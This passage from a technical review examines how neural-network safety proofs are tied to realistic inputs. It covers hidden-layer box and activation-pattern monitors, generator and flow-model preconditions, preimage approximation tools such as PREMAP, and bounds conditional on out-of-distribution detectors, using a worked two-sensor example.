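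Widening B before the proof avoids this problem. Cheng calculates how far each neuron's value could move if every number in a training input changed by up to Δ, and extends B's limits to match. The monitor then never warns about an input that close to a training example. On a laboratory race track, this cut the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The verifier has to prove the property on the wider box, which is harder.

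If engineers find valid inputs outside the set after the proof is finished, they may be able to enlarge the set without redoing the whole proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a proof that encloses the possible values at every layer. If the values from the enlarged set still fit inside the old enclosure at some later layer, the proof from that layer onward remains valid. In the paper's example, the old proof covered values from 0 to 12 for one neuron, and its value over the enlarged set reached only 6.2.

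### Activation patterns as the specification

Geng and colleagues use on-off patterns as the precondition, without a box at a particular layer. Their pattern for a class can include neurons from every hidden layer. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least a share δ of the class's training images, and off if it is off for at least that share. The remaining neurons can be on or off. The verifier must then show that the network assigns the class to every input that follows the pattern.

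Fixing a neuron also simplifies verification, because the verifier has to check only one case of that neuron's ReLU instead of both. In a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 fixes 745 neurons and leaves the other 279 unfixed.

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it. The table shows the counts that Geng and colleagues report for the MNIST test set, summed over the ten digits.

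| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1, the verifier found counterexamples for the digit 1 even among images within 0.2 of a training image. At δ = 0.99, it proved that every possible image that follows the pattern is classified as a 1. This single proof covers 84% of the test images of a 1, whereas the balls around training images covered none. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) later confirmed in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that even balls of radius 0.2 contain no MNIST test image.

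When the proof fails for a whole pattern, the engineer can restrict the proof to inputs that follow the pattern and lie in a ball around a known image. Geng and colleagues tried this with a network for CIFAR-10 colour photographs, where no usable pattern exists at δ = 1. At δ = 0.9 and ten times the usual radius, they succeeded for three of seven photographs, but each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

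The proof shows that matching the verified pattern is sufficient for the network to answer "1", but not that the image shows a 1. Geng and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the pattern as a reasonable "machine-checkable definition" of the digit 1. At δ = 0.99, 24 matches in the test set are between an image and the pattern of a different digit. If the verifier has proved that pattern, the network will give an answer that contradicts the image's label. They attribute such conflicts partly to images that people would also find hard to tell apart.

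High coverage is also easy to get if the pattern includes neurons close to the output. In the extreme case, the precondition "the score for 1 is the highest" covers every image that the network classifies as a 1, and the proof is trivial. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which learns preconditions with decision trees, comes close to this. One of its rules, for the digit 5, was right for every test image it matched and covered 78% of the relevant ones, but it sets limits on the last layer, which has ten neurons for the ten digits. A rule for the digit 2 at the layer before was right for only 95% of the test images it matched, although it had no exceptions in the training data.

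*Prophecy* can pass its rules to a verifier. It first encloses the inputs that support a rule in one box and their hidden values in another, and tries to prove the property for inputs that satisfy both. If that fails, it restricts the hidden values to those of a single example, and if that also fails, it fixes the input too. The last attempt always succeeds, but it proves no more than running the network once would. A monitor for the first kind of proof would have to check that the input and its hidden values both lie in their boxes.

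### Patterns with fewer neurons

Many neurons in a pattern may be unnecessary for the proof, and removing them enlarges the set of inputs it covers. The 2024 paper by Geng and colleagues looks for minimal patterns, from which nobody can release another neuron without losing the proof. It compares three methods:

- Coarsen releases one neuron at a time and calls the verifier. If the proof fails, it puts the neuron back.
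- StochCoarsen releases random groups of neurons, which takes far fewer calls.
- OptAdvPrune generates misclassified images and keeps the neurons whose state in such an image contradicts the pattern. It calls the verifier only at the end.

The table shows the results for the digit 0, with the same type of network as before and δ = 0.99.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
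|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

With a limit of five minutes per verifier call, Coarsen could take up to 63 hours for one digit. It keeps a neuron whenever the verifier runs out of time, so the result may not be minimal.

The 2024 paper reports 70% coverage for the original pattern of the digit 1, but the 2023 paper reported 84% for the same δ and type of network. The 2024 paper also accepts a pattern as a specification even if the proof holds only inside a ball, so an image can follow the pattern but lie outside the ball and have no proof.

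Geng and colleagues estimate that Coarsen made the region for the digit 0 about 10⁸ times larger by volume. An image has 784 pixels, so stretching every side of a box by 2.4% increases its volume by the same factor. The rise in test coverage is much better evidence of an improvement.

For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the team could not verify any patterns. They worked only with its fully connected layers, which have 8,192 neurons, and tested the patterns on images altered to cause errors. None of these images matched a pattern, but other altered images might.

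### Strange inputs that pass

A monitor at a hidden layer can't distinguish between inputs that produce the same hidden values. In the two-sensor network, the sensors' scale ends at 1, but the reading (40, 40) gives the same hidden values, (0, 0), as (0.5, 0.5). It therefore passes the check, and it also satisfies the property f ≤ 0.2. The output of zero correctly indicates that the sensors agree, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that they are working.

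Many inputs can share a pattern even in a small network. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues found 109,417 inputs that satisfied one pattern at the fifth layer of an ACAS Xu network. These inputs had produced thousands of different patterns in the earlier layers. Far more inputs can share a pattern in an image network, because it reduces millions of pixels to perhaps a few dozen values.

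Suppose a reflection on a wet, straight road produces the same hidden-layer values as a right bend. The monitor accepts the image, and the characterizer, which uses the same values, classifies it as a right bend. The network then steers right, and the car leaves the road. The proved property still holds for this image, because it only states that the network never steers far left in a right bend. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box may not belong to the box's class, and suggest running a different kind of detector in parallel.

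Ordinary images can cause the same problem. The chance-level result for adjacent traffic suggests that the last layers of the Audi network respond almost identically whether or not there is a car in the next lane. A monitor on those layers can't detect traffic unlike anything in the training data. An earlier layer would retain more of this information, but the verifier would have to analyse more of the network, and a box over more neurons gives each valid input more chances to fall outside it.

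An engineer could also check the output directly and block any command to steer far left while the characterizer indicates a right bend. This check needs no proof and works even for inputs that the box monitor rejects. But with the proof, the engineer knows before deployment that no accepted input will trigger the block, so the car won't lose its steering command in a familiar bend.

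## Restricting a proof to a learned model of the data distribution

A proof that starts at a hidden layer skips the earlier layers, so it depends on a monitor to connect it to real inputs. To get a proof about the whole network, an engineer can instead describe the inputs with a second network, join the two, and give the combined network to the verifier.

When the engineer knows the set of valid inputs exactly, Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use an auxiliary network to turn a box of numbers into the inputs that the precondition allows. In the two-sensor example, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1, t ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and the auxiliary network computes x₂ = min(1, max(0, x₁ + t)). ReLU neurons can compute minima and maxima, so a verifier that accepts only boxes can check exactly the strip of valid readings. Nobody can build such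 a network by hand for photographs, so researchers train one on data, and it represents the valid inputs only approximately.

### An autoencoder in the precondition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call the second network a specification network. It can stand for a condition that nobody can write in terms of pixels, such as "the image shows a stop sign". To restrict a proof to familiar inputs, they use an autoencoder g, which usually reconstructs images like its training data well and other images badly. The specification becomes

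*if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε, then P(x, f(x)),*

where P is the original property and d is the largest difference in any pixel. Xie and colleagues formally write the whole implication in the postcondition, but it has the same meaning as a precondition of d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε. This condition amounts to two linear inequalities per pixel. If both networks use ReLU, existing solvers can handle the query, and the team only had to extend the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once.

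For the two sensors, an autoencoder could compress each pair of readings to its mean and return the mean twice. Each reading's reconstruction error is then |x₁ − x₂|/2, so ε = 0.05 gives the condition |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1. But the impossible pair (40, 40), which the hidden-layer monitor accepted, also meets this condition because its reconstruction error is zero.

Xie and colleagues tested small classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The property required high confidence whenever a classifier assigned a given class to a familiar image. They ran 2,000 queries with different values of ε and confidence levels, and every query produced a counterexample. For the digits, they also ran the verifier without the autoencoder. Those counterexamples were often random noise, and none closely resembled the images in the dataset. The two digit counterexamples they show from the search with the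 autoencoder are much more recognisable, but two selected images are weak evidence about the rest.

### Searching the inputs of a generator

Toledo and colleagues put a generator in front of the network under test, f. They mostly use a variational autoencoder, whose decoder D turns a short list of latent numbers z into an image. Training pushes the latent numbers towards independent normal distributions. The verifier checks f(D(z)) for every z in the cube [−c, c]ᵈ, where d is the number of latent numbers.

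The first experiment used 20 properties and FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One property requires the network to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels an image "sneaker". The decoder took two latent variables as input and had 24 hidden neurons. Its usual output function, a smooth S-shaped curve, was unsuitable for most verifiers, so the experiment used a straight ramp built from ReLUs instead.

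No verifier could prove any of the properties over all images. With the decoder placed in front of the network, the verifier nnenum produced 25 proofs, which must include repeated runs because there were only 20 properties. However, the decoder takes only two latent numbers, so it can produce only a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of images. Almost every real image lies at least slightly off that surface, so the proofs cover the decoder's images but not the real images they resemble.

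Toledo and colleagues measured how realistic the counterexamples were by scoring how closely a larger variational autoencoder could reconstruct them. The median similarity rose from below 0.1 without the decoder to above 0.6 with it. Counterexamples generated with the decoder tended to score higher than real test images, so high scores probably reflect the smoothness typical of images from such models as well as realism.

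The choice of generator can also change the result. In a second experiment, the team looked for violations of ten properties in DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images. DroNet was too large for the verifiers, so the team used only an attack. The attack found violations of all ten properties without a generator, of six with a variational autoencoder, and of only two with a generative adversarial network, whose generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. An engineer would need to know which generator better represents the camera's images before deciding which violations to repair.

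Verifiers can now routinely handle some joined networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 competition in which a generator turns five numbers into a road image with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the two distances match, and a mismatch could come from an error in either network.

### Density level sets and VeriFlow

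VeriFlow, the method of Abu Zaid and colleagues, uses a flow model, which, unlike a decoder, directly provides a measure of how common each image is. A flow F is an invertible network that maps each latent point z to an input x with the same number of coordinates. The engineer chooses a simple distribution for z, and training adjusts F until the resulting distribution of x fits the data.

The flow assigns each input a density p(x), the probability per unit of volume around x. An upper density level set contains every input whose density exceeds a threshold t:

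*L(t) = {x : p(x) > t}.*

Lowering t enlarges the set. The engineer can choose t so that the set has a given probability q. With q = 0.9, for example, the set contains 90% of the inputs that the flow generates.

In most models, these sets have complicated curved boundaries. Two design choices make them manageable in VeriFlow:

- The latent density depends only on s = |z₁| + … + |z_d| and falls as s grows. Each latent level set therefore has the form s ≤ r, a diamond with flat sides that linear constraints can describe. The usual bell curve would give a ball.
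- F stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. The density at x is the density at z divided by that factor, so F preserves the order of densities and maps each latent level set exactly onto the level set of x with the same probability.

The main building block is an additive coupling layer. It splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b, leaves a unchanged, and replaces b with b + m(a), where m is a ReLU network. Subtracting m(a) reverses the step. The layer shifts points without changing volume, and linear layers mix the coordinates between such steps. The joined network is therefore piecewise linear, and the query becomes:

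*for every z with |z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ r, f(F(z)) lies in Y.*

A hand-made flow for the two sensors could be x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5z₁ and x₂ = x₁ + 0.1z₂. With r = 1, the level set is a thin diamond along the diagonal, and f never exceeds 0.1 on it. The diamond covers 53% of the valid strip and leaves out valid readings such as (0, 0.1). With r = 2, the level set contains the whole strip and f ≤ 0.2 still holds, but the set also contains the impossible readings (0.5, 0.7) and (1.5, 1.5).

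### Counterexamples and run times

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained one flow per digit on images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. They then used the flows in the confidence check that had produced only noise when it covered all possible images. Marabou returned recognisable 7s and 8s when the check was restricted to the level set with q = 0.01, which is the 1% of images with the highest density.

The threshold also lets an engineer search for unusual inputs. To check for overconfidence, the team describes taking the least dense 10% of the distribution and removing the most extreme 1%, because keeping it would leave the set unbounded. The verifier found odd but recognisable 0s and 9s that the classifier labelled with high confidence. Another passage describes the set for this test as the densest 1%, so it is unclear which region they searched.

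The timing tests used a property that holds, namely that the classifier labels every image in the region as a 0. Marabou and the approximate verifier ERAN both finished within seconds for classifiers of up to 15 layers, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower. Enlarging the region widened the gap much more. Marabou reached its 200-second time limit on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

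These proofs covered only part of the 1% level set because ERAN's shapes could not represent the full diamond. The 2026 version of the paper switches to full-size images of the digit 0 and checks that small changes never alter the classification. Marabou took 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 170 images one at a time. But it behaved erratically with several networks, so the team restricted the search to a small box containing less than 1% of the level set.

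With a perfect flow, even a proof over the complete 1% set would leave 99% of valid inputs unproved. The small set suits a search for realistic counterexamples, but a useful guarantee needs q close to 1, which the run times suggest would be far harder to prove.

### Checking the model against real data

A flow is invertible, so each held-out image has a latent point and therefore a value of s. An engineer can use these values to measure coverage and choose r so that the desired share of the images falls inside. If r is the largest of n values, a new input from the same source falls outside with probability 1/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.1% for 1,000 held-out images, by the same ranking argument as for a box. This holds even if the flow models the data badly, but a poor flow will require a large r and admit more unreal inputs.

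For the full-size images of 0, Abu Zaid and colleagues found that the distribution of s in real data differed from the model's by at most 3.75 percentage points, so the level sets contain roughly the intended share of images. The model did not pass their test of direction, in which positive and negative latent values should be equally common. Across the digits, only about half of the 784 coordinates passed. They concluded that parts of the level sets probably contain no real data.

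A verifier is likely to find those parts. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to return extreme points, such as the corners of the diamond, where one latent number is large and the rest are zero. Suppose there are 100 latent numbers with an average size of 1, each following a Laplace distribution, one of the distributions the team tried. Even the 1% level set has a radius r of about 78, so a corner has one latent number equal to 78. A given latent number exceeds 10 in size in only about one in 22,000 random draws. The team obtained better images by choosing a distribution in which s is usually around 3, whatever the number of dimensions, but the diamond still has corners where a single latent number accounts for all of s.

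Such a corner can be a counterexample that lies outside the valid domain, which makes a correct network fail verification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that engineers can then examine the counterexample to decide whether the fault lies in the network being verified or in the learned data model. When a proof succeeds on a level set that omits a rare valid input, such as a snowy image, engineers have no counterexample to alert them to the omission.

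### High density and typical inputs

In high dimensions, the inputs with the highest density are often not typical. Take 784 independent numbers that each follow a standard bell curve. Their joint density is highest when all of them are zero, where it is about e³⁹² times the density at an ordinary draw. But there is very little volume near that point. The volume at distance r from it grows in proportion to r⁷⁸³ while the density falls, so almost every draw lands at a distance of about √784 = 28.

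Toledo and colleagues overlook this effect when they state that a ball of radius 5 contains 99.99994% of the latent distribution. That figure is correct for a single latent dimension, but their drone models have 512, so samples lie about 22.6 from the centre and the ball contains practically none of them. The cube they verify avoids the problem because, with c = 5, it contains 99.97% of the distribution.

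Trained models show the same mismatch. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of clothing pictures that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, assign the highest density. They found cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, although the training data contained neither.

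An upper density level set always includes the highest-density points, even when they are atypical. If q is close to 1, the set also includes nearly all the typical inputs, so coverage is unaffected, but the verifier may return a black square as a counterexample. Nalisnick and colleagues propose using the typical set instead, which contains inputs whose log-density is close to the average. For VeriFlow, this would add a lower limit on s, which would exclude the centre of the diamond but not its corners, because density depends only on s and a corner can have the same s as an ordinary sample.

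The level set can also admit a whole category of images from outside the data distribution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow on one dataset and measured the density it assigned to another. They report results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training data | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
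|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

A level set of the second model that contains most photographs of animals and vehicles would therefore also contain most of the house numbers, so a verifier could refute an animal classifier with a picture of a house number. The effect persisted when the team restricted Glow to stretch volume equally everywhere, as VeriFlow does. Glow uses a different latent distribution from VeriFlow, so the figures may not be exactly the same for VeriFlow.

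More data and a better model would not remove the difficulty entirely. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even the true density depends on how the engineer represents the inputs. Suppose that a brightness x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every value has the same density. If the engineer records y = x² instead, which carries the same information, the density of y is 1/(2√y). This is highest near zero, so the densest 10% consists of every brightness below 0.1. A level set chosen to cover a share q of inputs does so under either representation, but the representation determines which valid inputs the proof leaves out.

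## Computing the inputs on which a property holds

The methods so far start with a set of inputs and ask a verifier whether the property holds on it. An engineer can also work backwards, by fixing the required outputs Y and computing which inputs produce them. Within a bounded region C, these inputs form the preimage of Y:

*{x in C : f(x) lies in Y}.*

For the two-sensor network f = |x₁ − x₂| and the requirement f ≤ 0.2, the preimage in the unit square is the band |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.2, which covers 36% of the square. The requirement fails everywhere outside this band, so it cannot be proved on any larger set. Computing the band requires no data.

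Computing exact preimages is rarely practical, because an exact method must process every region of the input space on which the network is linear. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an exact method took 53 minutes on average for a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

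### Inner and outer approximations

An inner approximation contains only inputs from the preimage, so the network gives a correct output on all of them. The engineer can use the set as X without further proof, although it may leave out other inputs on which the property holds.

An outer approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly more. Every input outside it violates the property, but inputs inside it may too. For the two sensors, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2 defines an outer approximation that covers 68% of the square. It excludes (1, 0) but includes (0, 1), where f is also 1, so it can't serve as a precondition.

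An outer approximation of the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs helps with a proof. It contains all of those inputs, so every input outside it is safe.

### The polytope method

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) builds an inner approximation from polytopes. PREMAP is its successor and also computes outer approximations. The method has five steps:

1. Write the output condition as g(x) ≥ 0. For the sensors, g = 0.2 − f.
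2. Find a linear function that never exceeds g on the region: a·x + b ≤ g(x). To do this, the tool encloses each ReLU whose input can have either sign between two straight lines. If the input z ranges from l to u, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the points where a·x + b ≥ 0. They satisfy g(x) ≥ 0, so they belong to the preimage. With several output conditions, each one contributes an inequality, and together the inequalities define a polytope.
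4. Adjust the slopes α to enlarge the polytope, using sampled points to estimate its volume.
5. Choose the piece of the region with the largest estimated gap between polytope and preimage, cut it in two, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on each half.

The engineer can stop at any time, because every polytope found so far is valid. To get an outer approximation, the tool uses a linear function that is never below g.

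On the whole unit square, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The linear upper bounds for the two neurons are (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, which sum to 1. The tool therefore derives only the bound f ≤ 1, so the first polytope is empty.

Halving both inputs gives four smaller squares. In the two squares off the diagonal, only one neuron can be active, so the bound is exact and the tool keeps a triangle in each. These triangles cover 4% of the unit square. In the two squares on the diagonal, the bound is f ≤ 0.5, which is still too loose. Quartering these two squares raises the covered area to 12%. Another round reduces the side of the diagonal squares to 0.125, below 0.2, so the tool accepts them whole. The 22 pieces it has kept now cover the full 36%.

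PREMAP can also cut a region by the sign of a neuron's input. In this example, that gives the whole band in two pieces, one on each side of the diagonal. On small control tasks, cutting the inputs usually works better because one cut can fix the signs of several neurons' inputs. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, PREMAP needed 3 polytopes with input cuts and 106 with neuron cuts. Images have too many inputs for input cuts to be practical, so PREMAP cuts by neuron there.

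### Proportions and run times

The pieces don't overlap, so their volumes add up. Dividing the total by the volume of C gives a lower bound on the proportion of C where the property holds.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on VCAS, a vertical collision-avoidance system by Julian and Kochenderfer. In the chosen scenario, the intruder is below and descending while the ownship climbs, so "clear of conflict" is the right advice. In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP found six polytopes that cover 90.8% of the scenario's volume. PREMAP stops when it reaches its coverage target, which was 90%, so the network may also give the right advice in much of the remaining 9.2%.

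The proof covers every input in the polytopes, but the percentage is an estimate, because the tool measures volumes by sampling. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence intervals to this estimate. For most of the paper's tasks, 2,000 samples gave 90% intervals less than one percentage point wide.

The next table gives PREMAP's results for inner approximations. The coverage column shows the share of the estimated preimage that the approximation covers, not the share of the whole region. The target coverage was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others.

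| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Share of preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS | 4, one of them fixed | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Classifying a digit, each pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

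The image result in the last row applies only to a small ball around one picture. Geng and colleagues found no test images even within 0.2 of a training image, so this precondition is unlikely to cover any other digit in the dataset.

PREMAP2, by Björklund and colleagues, chooses its cuts better than PREMAP and can handle convolutional networks, the usual type for images. They tested it on images of traffic signs partly covered by a patch that could show any pattern. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 reached 90% of the preimage in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP. The patches were at most 6 by 6 pixels, so at most 108 of an image's 3,072 input values could vary.

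### Box preconditions

*Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and Chen, 2024) presents PreBoxes, which produces a union of boxes rather than polytopes, which are hard to read in eight dimensions. PreBoxes divides the region into small boxes, tests sample points on the boundary of each, and keeps the boxes where every sample meets the condition. It then merges neighbouring boxes and passes them to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier can't prove that the condition holds throughout a box, PreBoxes may divide that box further and try again. The condition is fully proved for the final boxes, and the method also works for networks without ReLUs.

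Liu and colleagues compared PreBoxes with the 2023 polytope method on eight ACAS Xu queries, allowing ten minutes for each. The polytope method did better on three, covering 50% to 63% of the preimage, while PreBoxes covered 28% to 34%. On the other five, PreBoxes covered 5% to 33% and the polytope method found nothing. They also tested PreBoxes on the rule that neither strong turn may have the lowest score, on which Reluplex had timed out. Within an hour, PreBoxes covered 40% of the preimage for one network and 8% for another, over the full range of all five inputs.

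Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up the proof for greater speed. Their tool, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs and turns the branches into boxes. It accepts a box only if n samples from it all meet the condition, where

*n = ln δ / ln R.*

If less than a share R of the box met the condition, the probability that all n samples pass would be below δ. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379, and if all the samples pass, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of a given box meets the condition.

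On the formation-flying task, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while PREMAP covered 79% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. But about 0.3% of the volume in RF-ProVe's boxes violated the condition, and valid inputs could be concentrated there.

### Outer bounds with INVPROP

INVPROP, a tool by Kotha and colleagues, specialises in outer approximations. It uses the output condition to tighten the limits on hidden neurons, since only values that could lead to the required output matter. On the parking task, its outer set was 6% larger than the preimage after 0.8 seconds, slightly better than PREMAP's 8% after 1.1 seconds. The repeated tightening becomes slow in deeper networks. On the formation-flying task, INVPROP's set was still 88% too large after six minutes, while PREMAP came within 23% in nine seconds.

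Kotha and colleagues applied INVPROP to a network with an extra output that flags unfamiliar inputs. They computed an outer approximation of the inputs the network doesn't flag, so the network is certain to flag any input outside it. Björklund and colleagues added an inner approximation, and the network is certain not to flag any input inside it. Both guarantees cover only which inputs the network flags, and it can still be wrong about whether an input is unfamiliar. The test also had only two input dimensions.

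### Preconditions from neuron patterns and abstractions

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* starts from the pattern of neurons that are on and off for a single input with the right output. The network is linear on all inputs that share the pattern, so the output condition becomes one more linear inequality. At the sensor reading (0.5, 0.4), for example, the first neuron is on and the second is off. This pattern requires x₁ > x₂, and the output condition adds x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2, so the precondition is 0 < x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2, which is half of the band.

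In a large network, such a region may contain little more than the original input. The method enlarges it by removing neurons from the pattern, much as Coarsen does. It measures a pattern's "support" as the probability of the inputs that match it, estimated from data if the distribution is unknown. PREMAP and PreBoxes measure volume instead.

DeepInfer, by Ahmed and colleagues, infers preconditions on the data from a simplified model, or abstraction, of the network. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses Dijkstra's predicate transformer rules, which work backwards from a program's required result to the condition that must hold before the program runs. This reasoning proves something about the real network only if the abstraction accounts for everything the network can do. Without evidence of that, or a separate check by a verifier, the inferred condition is only a prediction of where the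 network is reliable.

### A share of volume is not a share of use

A computed region shows where the network meets the output condition, but not whether valid inputs lie there. The sensor band covers only 36% of the square but contains every valid reading. A network that met the condition everywhere except on the strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 would have a preimage covering 81% of the square, but it would fail on every valid reading.

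The percentage covered can depend heavily on the choice of C. On the pole-balancing task, Liu and colleagues used a wide region with cart speeds up to 100 and a small one with speeds up to 1. For one property, PreBoxes covered 80% of the preimage in the wide region within 21 seconds. The small region is only one part in 401,000 of the wide one, so we can infer almost nothing about its coverage from the 80%. When PreBoxes searched the small region directly, it covered 60% of the preimage there in 81 seconds.

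For images, volume is an even worse guide. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.08 has about 10⁻⁴⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 0.09. A precondition could therefore cover 75% of the larger ball's volume and still omit every change smaller than 0.08.

PREMAP2 lets the engineer weight each sampled input by how likely or important it is. Björklund and colleagues used this to check whether an income-prediction network favours men, taking the weights from a probability model of the population. The network predicted a high income for between 51.1% and 53.2% of women and between 66.9% and 68.5% of men. They conclude that the gap always exceeds their limit of 15 percentage points, but these average bounds don't establish that, because they allow any gap from 13.7 to 17.4 points. The result also depends on the population model.

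### Adding data or a run-time check

The engineer can measure the region's coverage with new valid inputs, as for a fitted set, and should then run the network on the inputs that fall outside the region. If the output is right, the region is too small at that point, and the tool can make its next cuts there. If the output is wrong, the network has failed on a valid input, which no choice of precondition can fix.

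An engineer who knows some constraints on valid inputs can add them to the region without a new proof, because every subset of an inner approximation is also an inner approximation. PREMAP accepts such constraints if they are linear and computes the proportion of the constrained set on which the property holds. For the sensor strip, that proportion would be 100%.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the region as a run-time monitor that sends inputs outside it to a backup controller. However, for a condition on the output alone, the engineer could run the network and check its output. This check accepts the whole preimage, so it rejects fewer inputs than a monitor based on an inner approximation.

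The region is more useful when the reading itself may be wrong. Suppose each input can be off by up to ε. A monitor can accept a reading only if some polytope in the region satisfies

*a·x + b ≥ ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)*

for each of its inequalities. Every input within ε of that reading then lies in the same polytope, including the true one, so the network would give an acceptable output for the true input as well. Checking the output for the reading alone can't establish this.

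## Making a guarantee conditional on out-of-distribution detection

A monitor can test whether a reading lies in a computed polytope by checking the polytope's inequalities. Engineers rarely have such inequalities for camera images, so they often use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects inputs whose score exceeds a threshold.

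### The argument and its bound

The guarantee rests on three premises:

1. A verifier has proved the property for every input in X.
2. The detector accepts exactly the inputs in A.
3. The system uses the network's output only for accepted inputs, and a backup handles the rest.

If A lies inside X, every output that the system uses satisfies the property. If A extends beyond X, the system can use a violating output only when the detector accepts the input and the input lies outside X. Therefore

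*P(the system uses a violating output) ≤ P(x in A and x not in X).*

Suppose that 2% of inputs lie outside X and the detector accepts 10% of them. The bound is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%, compared with 2% without a detector. Suppose also that the detector rejects 5% of the inputs inside X. The table shows the resulting breakdown of all inputs.

| | Inside X | Outside X |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 93.1% | 0.2% |
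| Rejected | 4.9% | 1.8% |

The detector therefore rejects 4.9% of all inputs even though the network would have been safe on them, and the backup has to handle 6.7% in total. At one reading per second, 0.2% is about 173 readings a day. The number of violations may be much lower, because the network can satisfy the property on inputs where this hasn't been proven.

These percentages depend on the operational profile, which is how often each input occurs in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this profile to define a network's probability of failure on demand, a measure from the safety standard IEC 61508. The 0.2% bounds that probability only for failures of the proved property, and a network can satisfy the property and still give a wrong answer.

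The argument also needs X to contain most familiar inputs. Small balls around MNIST training images contained none of the test images. With that X, even a perfect OOD detector would accept almost every test image although the proof covers none of them, and the bound would be close to 100%.

### Which unfamiliar inputs arrive

The "tenth" depends on the mix of inputs outside X as well as on the detector. Suppose these inputs are all either foggy images or images of foreign traffic signs, and the detector accepts 2% of the foggy images and 50% of the foreign signs. If five in six are foggy, it accepts 10% overall. If the car crosses a border on a clear day and the proportions reverse, it accepts 42%, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.84%. The share of inputs outside X will probably rise as well. Like the coverage figures for fitted sets, the bound gives no protection against an attacker who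 chooses the inputs.

Testing a detector on only one kind of unfamiliar data can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own tutorial for testing an out-of-distribution detector for handwritten digits only against pictures of clothing.

Conformal prediction can turn a sample of scores into a guarantee. Suppose an engineer has 50 independent inputs from outside X and sets the threshold so that the detector accepts only the four with the most familiar scores. A new input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks, so the detector accepts it with probability at most 5/51, or 9.8%. The same ranking argument gave the coverage of a box, and it works for any score.

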